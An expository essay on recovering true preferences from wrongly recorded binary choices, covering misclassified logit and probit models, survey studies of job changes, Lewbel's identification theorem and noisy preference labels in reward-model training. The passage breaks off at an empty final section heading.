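# Inferring preferences from wrongly recorded choices

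## Recorded choices and true choices

Inferring a preference means working out what a person wants from what they chose. Economists do this with survey answers and purchases, and AI developers do it with clicks, demonstrations of a task and comparisons between two outputs of an AI system. Some records of these choices name an option the person did not choose. For example, a rater comparing two answers from a language model may choose A but press the key for B, so the log lists B as the winner. Interview records can also be wrong because the respondent misunderstood the question or the interviewer ticked the wrong box.

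Econometricians call such a mistake misclassification of the dependent variable, because the choice is the variable they are modeling. Much of the later work builds on *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, a 1998 paper by Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton. Here, the true choice is the option the person chose, and the recorded choice is the option that appears in the data. A recording error is any mismatch between them, whether a respondent, a clerk, an interface or a sensor caused it, so the rater's slip of the finger counts as one.

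These errors do not average out in large samples. Suppose that 90 of 100 raters choose A, the other 10 choose B, and one log entry in ten is wrong, at random. On average, nine votes for A are recorded as votes for B and one vote for B is recorded as a vote for A, so the log shows 82 votes for A. With a million raters, A's recorded share would still be about 82%. Opinion looks more divided in the log than it is because more votes are wrongly moved away from the popular option than toward it.

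### How preferences produce choices

Working out how such errors affect an inferred preference requires a model of how preferences lead to choices. The usual one is the random utility model, in which an option's utility for a person is the sum of a part V, which depends on things the analyst can see (such as price or travel time), and a part e, which the analyst cannot see. The person picks the option with the highest utility. Between A and B, the probability of choosing A is therefore the probability that V(A) + e(A) exceeds V(B) + e(B). For given values of V, this probability depends on how the unseen parts vary.

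McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the idea to Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927 for judgements of physical stimuli. Thurstone let the unseen parts follow normal distributions, and the result is the probit model: the probability of choosing A is the normal cumulative curve evaluated at V(A) − V(B), divided by a constant for the amount of noise. If the unseen parts instead follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the result is the logit model:

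P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))))

The two curves look much alike, but the logit is easier to work with because its log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P), equal the utility difference V(A) − V(B). A probability of 0.50 means a difference of zero, 0.60 a difference of 0.41, and 0.90 a difference of 2.20.

The logit has a known weakness that appears only with more than two options, which McFadden illustrates with a pony and a bicycle. Suppose people split evenly between the two, and then a second bicycle is added that differs from the first only in colour. One would expect the pony to keep half the choices. But in a logit the odds between any two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, so each of the three gets a third.

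AI developers know the two-option logit as the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards in place of utilities. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) defines the probability that a person prefers one response to another, given a prompt, as the logistic function of the difference between the two responses' rewards. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this model is the basis of the most common objective for training reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that only reward differences matter and that preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will very probably prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that real preferences violate both assumptions. The same choice rule also appears in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward a person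 pursues from their actions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains the link.

### Chance, misperception and recording error

A log entry may show B for a rater for whom A has the higher V. The unseen part of utility may have happened to favour B that day, in which case the entry correctly records the rater's choice. Without some chance in choices, every comparison would come out the same way every time, and an analyst could learn only which option people prefer. A 60–40 or 90–10 split also gives information about the strength of the preference. But the meaning of "strength" here is unclear, because, as McFadden points out, one person whose utilities shift from occasion to occasion is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing tastes. A probability of 0.60 may come from raters who waver, or from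 raters who have firm preferences but disagree with each other.

A recorded choice may also come from misperception, a mistaken view of the options or their outcomes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a labeler who rewards a confident but wrong answer. The log records the labeler's choice accurately, but the labeler would not have made it with a better understanding of the two answers.

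Or the rater chose A and the log is wrong.

Asking the rater further questions would help to distinguish these explanations. If the rater chose B by chance, they will mostly choose A when the comparison is repeated. If they misperceived the answers, they will keep choosing B until somebody points out the mistake. If their choice was recorded wrongly, asking which answer they picked will reveal the error. Datasets seldom include such follow-ups, and in most of them the three causes produce entries that look identical. Most of the cases below concern recording error, but the last concerns raters who misperceive the options.

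### From the true probability to the recorded one

Write 1 for a choice of A and 0 for a choice of B. Let α0 be the probability that a true 0 appears in the data as a 1, and α1 the probability that a true 1 appears as a 0. A recorded 1 can come about in only two ways, from a true 1 that survived or from a true 0 that flipped:

P(recorded 1) = (1 − α1) × P(true 1) + α0 × (1 − P(true 1))

P(recorded 1) = α0 + (1 − α0 − α1) × P(true 1)

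The second line only collects terms. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, writes P(true 1) as the logit or probit curve. When both error rates are zero, the equation reduces to the ordinary logit or probit. When the two kinds of error are equally likely, a single flip rate ε replaces both rates, and the equation becomes ε + (1 − 2ε) × P(true 1). *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses this version for reversed labels in pairwise comparisons.

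The equation does not distinguish between causes of wrongly recorded choices. A rater who answers one comparison in five by tossing a coin produces the same statistical pattern as a careful rater with a flip rate of 10%, because half of the coin tosses give the right answer.

The records are useful only if α0 + α1 is below 1. At exactly 1, the second term is zero and the recorded probability equals α0 whatever the person prefers. Above 1, a recorded A becomes more likely as people like A less. Choice data alone cannot rule out a sum above 1. In a Bradley-Terry model, a flip rate of 10% with one set of rewards predicts the same recorded choices as a flip rate of 90% with the sign of every reward reversed, which is why *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* treats the flip rate as identifiable only below one half. Hausman calls the condition relatively weak, and for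 surveys that seems fair. Mondal and Wang (2024), in *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes*, cite studies in which each kind of misreporting usually stays below 50%, which keeps the sum below 1.

The marginal effect of a feature of the options is the change in the true probability per unit change in that feature. If the error rates are constant, the recorded probability changes by 1 − α0 − α1 times as much as the true one. With both rates at 10%, a price cut that raises the true probability of buying from 0.50 to 0.60 raises the recorded probability from 0.50 to 0.58. Meyer and Mittag, in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, credit this result to the 1998 paper and stress that it requires the errors to be unrelated to the explanatory variables. Denteh and Nguimkeu (2025) show in *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* that if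 the error rates vary from person to person, the bias can go in either direction.

Probabilities shrink evenly, then, but the preferences behind them do not. With both error rates at 10%, the log-odds change as follows.

| True probability | Recorded probability | True log-odds | Recorded log-odds | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 77% |
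| 0.90 | 0.82 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 69% |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 46% |

The distortion is greatest for strong preferences, because the recorded probability can never rise above 0.90, nor the recorded log-odds above 2.20, however much people prefer A. This also explains why small error rates matter. Hausman reports that in the simulations of the 1998 paper as little as 2% misclassification could cause significant bias, even in large samples. This is plausible near the ends of the scale. With both rates at 2%, a true probability of 0.99 is recorded as 0.97, and the log-odds fall from 4.60 to 3.49. The same problem arises in language-model training. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, work with the two-rate equation and show that direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a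 separate reward model, fits the log-odds of the recorded probability when the goal is to fit those of the true probability.

Because the compression is uneven, no single rescaling undoes it. Suppose A's reward is one unit higher than B's, and B's is one unit higher than C's. At a 10% flip rate, the recorded log-odds are 0.78 for A over B, 0.78 for B over C, and 1.42 for A over C. In a plain Bradley-Terry model, the third number must equal the sum of the first two, which is 1.55 before rounding, so no set of rewards reproduces all three. If the true choices follow a logit, this misfit is evidence about the error rate, and analysts of job changes in US surveys have used evidence of this kind.

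The two error rates were equal in these examples. Equal rates never turn a minority into a majority, but unequal rates can. Suppose that 40% of people choose A, and that every vote for A is recorded correctly but one in five votes for B is recorded as a vote for A. The data then show A ahead with 52%. The errors cancel at one true probability of choosing A, where A wrongly gains as many votes as it wrongly loses. An analyst who does not know the error rates cannot tell whether the errors cancel in the data.

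### Why linear regression gives a false sense of safety

This may surprise anyone who learned statistics through linear regression, where the textbook result is that errors in the outcome are fairly harmless. Suppose an analyst regresses household spending on income, and households misstate their spending by amounts unrelated to their income or to anything else in the model. Hausman explains that these errors, known as classical errors, add to the random error already in the regression. The estimated slope is still right on average, and although it is less precise, more data will make up for that.

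An error in a 0/1 record can only make it too low when the truth is 1 and too high when the truth is 0, so the error is negatively correlated with the truth, as Mondal and Wang note. The slope of a straight line fitted to the 0/1 records still shrinks by the factor 1 − α0 − α1 when the misclassification rates are constant, so the bias does not come from the curvature of the logit. The Census Bureau working-paper version of *Misclassification In Binary Choice Models* states more generally that such errors bias both linear and non-linear models.

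### What the data can settle

An analyst who knew α0 and α1 could use the central equation to recover the true probability, by subtracting α0 from the recorded probability and dividing by 1 − α0 − α1. Usually the analyst does not know them, and then has to ask what even unlimited data could reveal. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from other models that predict the same observations. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would leave only one possible value for it. For example, if the flip rate is known to be 10%, a recorded share of 82% is consistent only with a true share of 90%, so the true share is identified.

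Suppose instead that the analyst knows only that the flip rate is between zero and 10%. The recorded 82% is then consistent with any true share from 82% to 90%. The true share is partially identified, meaning that even unlimited data would only narrow it to a range. A larger sample would measure the 82% more precisely without narrowing that range.

Mondal and Wang derive such limits on the error rates from data, using a variable that shifts the true choice but not the errors, such as a lottery for eligibility to join a training programme. Suppose 50% of the eligible and 10% of the others report taking part. If the two error rates add up to less than 1, the recorded share in each group must lie between α0 and 1 − α1. So α0 is at most 10%, α1 is at most 50%, and true participation among the eligible is between 44% and 100%, a wide range that rests on few assumptions.

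Error rates can be measured more directly with validation data, which contain both the true choice and the recorded one, by counting the mismatches. For instance, a household's survey answer about a benefit can be compared with the agency's payment record. Such linked records are hard to obtain, and some surveys check only one of the possible answers. In the 1996 Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US health survey, interviewers asked people who reported health insurance to show their card. About 77% of those who reported private cover could do so, according to a study that Denteh and Nguimkeu cite. People who reported no insurance had nothing to show, so their answers went unchecked. A missing card also does not prove that someone is uninsured, so even the checked answers are not certain.

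## Job changes in US surveys: error rates estimated from choices alone

Analysts often have only the recorded choices and a few facts about the people who made them, without any validation data. Hausman and colleagues showed that both error rates can still be estimated if the analyst assumes a shape for the choice curve. As an example, they studied whether American workers had changed jobs, using the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly government survey of households, and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), which interviews the same families repeatedly over the years.

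Surveys like these seldom ask people directly whether they have changed jobs. Researchers infer it from how long people say they have worked for their present employer, and count a job change when that is shorter than the time since the last interview. The answers are often inconsistent. Bergin (2011), who studied job mobility in Ireland, cites a 1992 study of the PSID by Brown and Light. Workers gave the same starting date at every interview for only 7% of the 3,318 jobs in that study, and for 54% the dates spanned more than six months. Many of these errors do no harm, since a worker who gives 1972 one year and 1980 the next has clearly not just changed jobs. But suppose a worker who has held the same job since 1993 is interviewed in January 1995 and January 1996. If she says at the second interview that she started in the summer of 1995, the data will show a job change that never happened.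 If another worker did change jobs that summer but says she started in 1993, the data will not show the change.

Not every job change is a choice, because some people move only after their employer lays them off. Of the 730 job changes in one of Bergin's Irish samples, 224 were involuntary. The coefficients in a random utility model are meant to describe what makes moving attractive, but if the data include layoffs, they also reflect which workers employers let go.

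### Estimating errors and preferences together

The method starts from the central equation, which gives the probability that the survey shows a job change as α0 + (1 − α0 − α1)F(xβ). Here F is the probit or logit curve, and xβ is the worker's index, the sum of the worker's features x (experience, education and so on), each multiplied by its coefficient β. A worker with a higher index is more inclined to move.

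Hausman and colleagues estimate the unknowns by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the values that make the actual records as probable as possible. With y = 1 for a recorded job change and y = 0 for a recorded stay, the quantity to maximize is a sum over all workers:

log L = Σ { y log[α0 + (1 − α0 − α1)F(xβ)] + (1 − y) log[1 − α0 − (1 − α0 − α1)F(xβ)] }

Each worker adds only one of the two terms to the sum, the logarithm of the probability of what the survey recorded. A computer adjusts α0, α1 and β together until the sum stops rising. An ordinary probit or logit assumes both error rates are zero, so an estimated rate clearly above zero is evidence of misclassification.

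An unlikely recorded move can be explained by either a recording error or weaker coefficients. Suppose a worker's features give a true probability of moving of one in a thousand, but the survey records a move. In an ordinary probit, this record contributes log(0.001), or −6.9, to the log-likelihood. The model can fit the record better only by flattening the curve to give such workers a higher probability of moving, which weakens the coefficients. If both error rates are 5%, the record has a probability of about 0.051 and contributes only −3.0. However, each similar worker correctly recorded as a stayer then contributes −0.05 instead of almost zero. Going from no errors to 5% therefore improves the fit for this group only if more than about one in eighty of its members are recorded as movers.

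### Why the shape of the curve matters

The method would fail if the curve were a straight line. With F(xβ) = a + bx, the recorded probability is also a straight line in x. Its intercept and slope cannot determine four unknowns (α0, α1, a and b), so for any error rates, some a and b will fit equally well. All the information about errors comes from the true curve's bend. Econometricians call this identification by functional form, and Hug (2010), in *The Effect of Misclassifications in Probit Models*, describes it as a limitation of the method.

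Near even odds a logit is almost straight. If z is the difference in utility between two options, F(z) is about 1/2 + z/4 when z is small. With a single flip rate ε, the recorded probability is then

P(recorded) ≈ 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)z/4

The flip rate and the strength of preference appear only as a product, so mild preferences recorded accurately look the same as stronger ones recorded with more errors. Below, the preference for an option grows with a feature x, such as a wage gain. The three columns combine different flip rates with different coefficients so that the product is always 0.8.

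| x | No errors, coefficient 0.80 | 10% flipped, coefficient 1.00 | 20% flipped, coefficient 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.598 | 0.596 |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.761 |
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.886 | 0.797 |
| 6 | 0.992 | 0.898 | 0.800 |

At x = 0.5 the three differ by less than half a percentage point, and telling them apart would take a very large sample. At x = 4 they differ by up to 16 points. With errors, the recorded curve levels off early, approaching 1 − α1 as the index rises and α0 as it falls. Most of the information about the error rates therefore comes from the tails.

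Bergin showed this with simulated data in which 10% of job changes and 10% of non-changes were recorded wrongly. Nobody with the lowest index values had changed jobs, but about 10% were recorded as having done so. Everybody with the highest values had changed jobs, and about 90% were recorded correctly. When α0 was 5% and α1 was 50%, the recorded shares of job changers at the low and high ends were about 5% and 50%.

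In real data, however, a floor above zero can arise without recording errors. Suppose that every year 5% of workers lose their jobs in plant closures and find new ones, whatever their experience or education. The true probability of a job change is then 0.05 + 0.95F(xβ), which is the central equation with α0 = 5% and α1 = 0, even though every record is correct. Psychologists fit the same equation to perceptual judgements and call the error rates lapse rates. Experimental economists fit it to choices between gambles and call them trembles. In both cases, the chooser usually makes the error, rather than the recorder. The estimate of α0 measures how often unlikely outcomes appear in the data, and attributing all of them to recording errors requires a further assumption.

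### The estimates for job changes

Using a probit curve and CPS data from January 1987, Hausman and colleagues estimated that the survey wrongly recorded a job change for 6% of workers who had stayed (α0) and missed 31% of real job changes (α1). Hausman reports that both estimates were very precise and that many of the coefficients changed substantially once the model allowed for errors. An earlier working paper, Hausman and Morton (1994), *Misclassification of a Dependent Variable in a Discrete Response Setting*, also found that errors were much more common for job changers than for stayers.

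Studies that compare workers' answers with company records make an α1 as high as 31% believable. In one study that Bergin cites, 45% of a manufacturer's employees correctly reported the year the company hired them. 90% came within a year of it, but even a one-year mistake can make a survey show a job change that didn't happen or miss one that did.

However, few workers are almost certain to change jobs within a year, so there are few observations at the upper end of the curve, where α1 would be visible. An estimate of α1 therefore depends on the assumption that the probit has the right shape in the region where there are data. If the shape is wrong, the estimate can be wrong even if its standard error is small.

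With these two rates, the recorded share of an option is 0.06 + 0.63 times its true share. If people truly choose an option 65% of the time, its recorded share is 47%. An analyst using a logit model would then estimate a utility difference of −0.12 instead of the true +0.62, and conclude that people slightly prefer the other option. The same reversal happens to any option with a true share between 50% and about 70%.

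The overall rate of job changes can also look right when many individual records are wrong. The two kinds of error cancel when the true share is about 16%. The survey would then show about 16%, but nearly a third of the workers it listed as job changers would have stayed where they were. Such data would be good enough for an agency that wanted only the overall rate, but in a study of what kind of worker changes jobs, the wrongly listed stayers would make job changers look more like stayers than they are.

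Bergin (2009), in *Measurement Error in Survey Data*, applied the same estimator to Irish workers between 1995 and 2001. Of the 9,377 observations, 927 (9.9%) were recorded as job changes. The estimate of α0 was 0.9%, not clearly different from zero, and the estimate of α1 was 54%. Those figures imply a true rate of about 20% a year, twice the recorded one. The estimated effect of an extra year of work experience on the probability of moving went from −1.0 to −4.2 percentage points, and most other effects became two to three times as large.

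These results are much less secure than the American ones. The standard error of α1 was 20 percentage points, so a conventional 95% interval runs from about 15% to 93%. At the lower end the true rate of job changes would be 11%, hardly different from the recorded rate, and at the upper end it would exceed 100%. Bergin rejects the model without errors because α1 is statistically significant, but the likelihood gives little support for that conclusion. Allowing for errors raised the log-likelihood by only 1.4, which is too little to prefer the model with errors on the usual test, although the test is only approximate here because the same workers appear several times.

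The Irish coefficients also show that correcting for errors increased the estimated strength of preferences overall but barely changed their relative sizes. Working in a firm with more than 50 employees lowered the index by 0.18 in the plain probit and by 0.28 in the corrected one. Feeling overskilled for one's job raised it by 0.21 and 0.32, respectively. All the larger effects grew by roughly the same proportion, and the ratio of the large-firm effect to the overskilling effect went only from 0.84 to 0.89. Near even odds, a higher flip rate can have the same effect on recorded choices as weaker preferences.

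### How well the estimator works in simulations

Hausman and colleagues simulated samples of 5,000 observations, so they knew the true coefficients and could measure the error in the estimates. They reversed 2%, 5% or 20% of the outcomes at random. According to Hug, the index was −1 + 0.2x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.6x3, with x1 normally distributed and x2 and x3 uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The corrected estimates were much closer to the true values than those of a plain probit.

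Hug, a political scientist, pointed out that most studies in his field have fewer than 5,000 observations. He repeated the exercise with samples of 1,000 to 5,000 observations, drawing 1,000 datasets for each setting. He measured performance by the root mean squared error, which combines bias and random scatter into a typical distance between the estimate and the true value. The results below are for the coefficient with a true value of 1.5, when the two error rates were equal and the model estimated a single rate.

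| True error rate | Observations | Typical miss, corrected | Typical miss, plain probit | Converged runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 574 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 725 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.25 | 677 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 871 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 1.88 | 0.75 | 729 |
| 20% | 5,000 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 957 |

At a 20% error rate, a plain probit misses by 0.75 with either 1,000 or 5,000 observations, because nearly all of the miss is bias. The corrected estimator has little bias in large samples but much more scatter, so it does better only when the error rate is high enough and the sample large enough. At a 2% error rate, the plain probit was more accurate for every coefficient, even with 5,000 observations. This is consistent with the finding that 2% misclassification can cause significant bias, since a biased estimate can still be closer to the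 truth than an unbiased one with more scatter. The correction did somewhat better on the two smaller slopes, where 2,000 observations were already enough for it to beat the plain probit at a 20% error rate.

Estimating α0 and α1 separately was even harder. When the two true rates were equal, the plain probit estimated all coefficients better at every sample size tested. With both rates at 20% and 1,000 observations, the corrected estimate of the coefficient whose true value was 1.5 was typically off by 54.5, compared with 0.74 for the plain probit. Hug found that assuming equal rates often gave better estimates than a plain probit even when the rates differed, particularly for the slopes when one rate was 20%.

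The search for the maximum often failed to converge, meaning that it did not settle on an answer. With two separate error rates of 2% and 1,000 observations, it converged in 431 of 1,000 datasets. When one error rate varied with x1, it converged in only 13 datasets in the worst setting. Hug reports the typical misses only for runs that converged, so they may make the correction look better than it would be for a researcher who has a single dataset and cannot draw another when the search fails.

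Much of the trouble comes from the design of the simulation. Even at fairly extreme values of x1, the true probabilities run only from about 2% to 82%, so hardly any observations lie where the curve would flatten at the top. Bergin varied this range. With 10,000 observations, a single widely spread feature and 10% errors, a plain probit estimated a true coefficient of −1.5 as −0.51, while the corrected model's estimates averaged −1.41. Bergin then restricted the feature to eleven values between −0.5 and 0.5, so that true probabilities ran only from 5% to 40%. With 1% errors, the average estimate of α1 was 38%, and the coefficient was estimated as −1.43 by the plain probit and −2.13 by the corrected model. Spreading the feature from −2 to 2 brought the estimates of α1 back to about 1%.

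A single yes/no feature is worse than a narrow range because it divides people into only two groups, and two recorded shares cannot determine four unknowns (two error rates, an intercept and a slope). Bergin could not get such a model to converge usefully, but a model with five yes/no features, which sort people into up to 32 groups, worked fairly well. Very low error rates are also a problem in small samples. With 1,000 observations and a 1% error rate, only about ten records are wrong, and the search converged in 542 of 1,000 runs.

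The estimates also depend on the starting values used in the search. In the Irish job data, Bergin got the same answer when both error rates started between zero and 0.32. From about 0.32 to 0.45, the search made no progress. At 0.46, it reached the mirror-image solution, which has reversed signs and error rates that add up to more than 1. The remedy is to try many starting points and discard any mirror-image solution.

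Correcting for recording errors can also shrink an estimated effect, even though such errors generally bias effects toward zero. Hug reanalyzed a study of political protest covering 2,019 country-years and estimated error rates below 1%. Allowing for these errors cut the largest possible effect of discrimination on the outbreak of protest from 4.3 percentage points to 0.3. The log-likelihood rose by 14, ten times as much as in the Irish study, so the plain probit clearly fitted poorly. We can't tell from the likelihood whether coding errors or something else missing from the model caused the poor fit.

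### Dropping the assumed curve

Hausman and colleagues also offered a method that does not assume a probit or logit. It relies on a much weaker condition, that workers with a higher index are more likely to be recorded as job changers. This holds as long as α0 + α1 is below 1 and the error rates are the same for everyone, because errors then compress the probability curve without changing the order of workers along it.

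The first step, rank estimation, pairs every recorded job changer with every recorded stayer. It chooses the coefficients that maximize the count of pairs in which the job changer has the higher index. Wrong records reverse some pairs, but in a large sample the true coefficients still give the highest count.

This recovers only relative coefficients. Doubling all of them, or adding a constant to everyone's index, leaves every comparison between workers the same, so the ranking does not determine the scale or the intercept. The ratios are enough for many purposes. If a model of job choice contains pay and commuting time, the ratio of their coefficients gives the pay rise that would make up for a longer commute, whatever the flip rate. But the ratios do not show how likely anyone is to move, or whether most people prefer moving to staying. At the CPS error rates, an option that 65% of people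 choose would look like a minority choice, even if the analyst had correctly ranked who was most inclined to choose it.

The second step, isotonic regression, estimates the probability of a recorded job change at each value of the index. It fits the closest curve that never falls as the index rises, and assumes nothing else about the curve's shape. Suppose workers are sorted into five equal groups, from lowest index to highest, and the shares recorded as changing jobs are 7%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 69%. The second share is lower than the first, so the procedure replaces both with their average, 6%. If nobody in the lowest two groups truly changed jobs and everybody in the highest group did, α0 is 6% and α1 is 100% − 69% = 31%.

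That last condition takes the place of the probit curve. If a tenth of the workers in the top group actually stayed, some of the missing 31% are workers who really stayed, and the estimate of α1 is too high. Without an assumed curve, the analyst cannot extrapolate beyond the people in the data, so the lowest and highest steps strictly give only upper limits on the error rates. Lewbel later worked out conditions under which the data identify the model without a known distribution.

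For the CPS, Hausman reports that this second method gave error rates quite similar to the probit's. This is good evidence that the probit's shape did not produce the result. It is weaker evidence that the errors are well understood, because both methods assume that the error rates are constant and attribute to misclassification whatever keeps the recorded curve away from 0 and 1.

Abrevaya and Hausman extended rank methods in 1999 to outcomes with more than two values, such as the length of a spell of unemployment. They require that, for any threshold, a person with a larger true value be at least as likely to report something above it as a person with a smaller true value. With two options, this means that the error rates add up to no more than 1. Rounding usually satisfies the condition. By Hausman's account, about 37% of unemployed workers in the CPS overstated how long they had been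 out of work, and answers cluster at whole months. If one person rounds seven weeks up to eight and another rounds nine down to eight, they report the same length, which does not violate the condition. It would fail if people who had been unemployed for two years typically reported shorter spells than people who had been unemployed for one.

Models that ignore misreporting usually show that higher unemployment benefits significantly lengthen unemployment. When Abrevaya and Hausman applied the method to unemployment spells, allowing for misreporting, they found a much smaller effect that was no longer statistically significant.

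Rank methods also fail when the chance of an error depends on the worker and not only on the true outcome. If two workers are equally inclined to move but one is more likely to misdate a job, their recorded probabilities will differ, and the method will wrongly rank one as more inclined to move. The Irish data suggest this may be a problem. Bergin counted jobs with conflicting starting dates recent enough to create or hide a job change. They made up 76% of the jobs of workers with less than ten years' experience and 31% of the jobs of those with thirty years or more. The likelihood method can let error rates vary with experience, but when Bergin tried this, the estimate of α1 for workers with less than twenty years' experience was imprecise, at 42% with a standard error of 35 percentage points.

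## Lewbel's theorem: identification without a known distribution

The rank method does not need a probit or logit curve, but it assumes that error rates are the same for everyone, and the Irish job data cast doubt on that. Lewbel (2000), in *Identification of the Binary Choice Model with Misclassification*, proved that an analyst with unlimited data could recover the preferences and the error rates even if the error rates depended on people's characteristics in unknown ways and the distribution of the unseen part of utility were also unknown. The analyst would need a continuous variable that affects what people choose but not how often the record is wrong, a requirement econometricians call an exclusion restriction.

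### Why the error rates cancel

Suppose a shop offers a product at many different discounts, and a survey records who bought it. Let v be the discount and x the customer's other characteristics. A customer buys if v + xβ + e is above zero, where e is the unseen part of utility and is unrelated to v and x. The coefficient of v is 1, so β measures everything else in units of the discount. F is the probability curve that e implies, and its slope f is a density, such as the bell curve behind a probit. The recorded probability r is then

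r(v, x) = α0(x) + [1 − α0(x) − α1(x)] F(v + xβ)

Both error rates can vary with x in any way, but neither depends on v.

The first step is to hold x fixed and ask how r changes with the discount. The term α0(x) does not change, so it disappears from the first and second derivatives:

∂r/∂v = [1 − α0(x) − α1(x)] f(v + xβ)

∂²r/∂v² = [1 − α0(x) − α1(x)] f′(v + xβ)

Dividing the second line by the first cancels the bracket and leaves f′/f, which contains no error rates. The table shows this for two groups of customers with the same index, v + xβ = 1, when F is a logit.

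| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates α0 and α1 | 10% and 10% | 5% and 35% |
| True probability of buying | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Recorded probability | 0.685 | 0.489 |
| First derivative | 0.157 | 0.118 |
| Second derivative | −0.073 | −0.055 |
| Ratio of second to first | −0.462 | −0.462 |

The ratios correctly show that the two groups are equally inclined to buy, although the recorded probabilities make group B look much less interested in the product.

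The ratio also identifies the index. It depends on v and x only through v + xβ, so customers with different characteristics have the same ratio when their indexes are equal. If parents at a $10 discount have the same ratio as other customers at $14, and the same $4 gap appears at every other discount, then being a parent is worth $4 off the price. This works for a logit or a probit because the ratio falls as the index rises, so each ratio corresponds to only one value of the index. It would fail for an exponential density, whose ratio is the same everywhere.

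The next step is to recover the distribution from the ratio f′/f. This ratio is the slope of log f, so integrating it along the index gives log f except for an unknown constant, and therefore f except for an unknown multiplier. The area under a density is 1, which determines the multiplier if the data cover the whole range of the index. Dividing the first derivative of r by f then gives 1 − α0(x) − α1(x). For group B this is 0.118/0.197, or 0.60, so its two error rates sum to 40%.

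Separating the two error rates requires the level of F as well as its slope, and finding the level requires extreme values of the variable. As with job changes, the recorded share equals α0 at a price nobody would truly pay and 1 − α1 at a discount so large that everybody buys. If the true probabilities in the data ran only from 30% to 70%, the analyst could still find β but could not tell how much of the density lay outside that range. The analyst could learn that the bracket for group A is a third larger than the one for group B, but not the size of either bracket.

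The error rates would also cancel out of the ratio if they added up to more than 1. But an analyst who knows that discounts never make people less likely to buy can rule this out by checking that recorded purchases rise with the discount.

### From the proof to an estimate

Lewbel judged the estimators that follow from this proof to be impractical. Group A illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the survey covers 1,000 of its members at each of three discounts, which put the index at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The recorded shares will be about 59.8%, 68.5% and 75.4%. The second increase is 1.8 percentage points smaller than the first, and this difference is the only evidence about the second derivative. The difference has a standard error of 3.6 points, twice its size. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of the difference would take about 100,000 people at each discount. Finding β is even harder, because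 it requires knowing how the ratio changes with v and x, which involves third derivatives.

The theorem is still useful because it shows that the data contain the information and that a better estimator might extract it. Preference data for language models allow an easier approach. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) trains a model on comparisons without assuming a particular curve relating reward differences to choices. One of its three methods ranks comparisons, much as the rank method ranks workers. None of the three needs an excluded variable, because the reward gap between answers A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. With at least three possible answers to a prompt and enough variety among them, this requirement determines the rewards up to their scale and a constant for each prompt. Training does not need the scale, because a limit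 on how far the model may move from its starting point takes its place.

A constant flip rate changes only the shape of the curve, which Kallus does not fix in advance. But these methods, like the rank method, would fail if the flip rate varied from prompt to prompt. Lewbel's theorem covers that case, though it requires the excluded variable.

### Price as the excluded variable

Price is a natural candidate because it affects most purchases, it can take almost any value, and an experimenter can assign it at random. Economists assign prices at random in contingent valuation surveys, which ask people whether they would pay a stated amount for something with no market price. Parsons and Myers (2016), in *Fat Tails and Truncated Bids in Contingent Valuation*, asked 1,382 people in New Jersey and Delaware to vote on a programme to protect the red knot, a migratory shorebird. Each person saw one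 of twelve amounts, from $25 to $10,000, as a one-time tax on their household.

Roughly 30% to 40% voted yes at prices between $200 and $500. The share was 20% to 25% above $1,000, and still 23% at $10,000. Only 12% of respondents had heard of the red knot before the survey, so it is hard to believe that nearly a quarter of households would pay $10,000 to protect it. If the true choice is the vote a person would cast in a real referendum, most of the yes votes at $10,000 look like recording errors. The 23% is then an estimate of α0 from the extreme end of the price range, as in the theorem.

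Random assignment ensures that people who see a high price do not differ from those who see a low one, but the error rate can still depend on the price. Parsons and Myers attribute the high yes rates to hypothetical bias, meaning that respondents do not treat the question as a real trade-off with money. They list possible forms of this bias, including yea-saying (a tendency to say yes whatever the question) and anchoring. A respondent who anchors may take a price of $3,000 as a hint that the programme is worth about that much. The false yes rate α0 then rises with the price, which adds a term to the derivative of r, so the error rates no longer cancel.

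There is some evidence that the choice of prices matters in this way. In *Bid Design and Yea Saying in Single-Bounded, Dichotomous-Choice Questions*, Boyle, MacDonald and colleagues (1998) combined simulations with a field experiment and found that yea-saying became worse when prices clustered at a few high levels. Records of real purchases can have the opposite problem. In a survey about last year's spending, people probably forget a $5 purchase more often than a $500 one, so α1 would fall as the price rises.

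### People who always give the same answer

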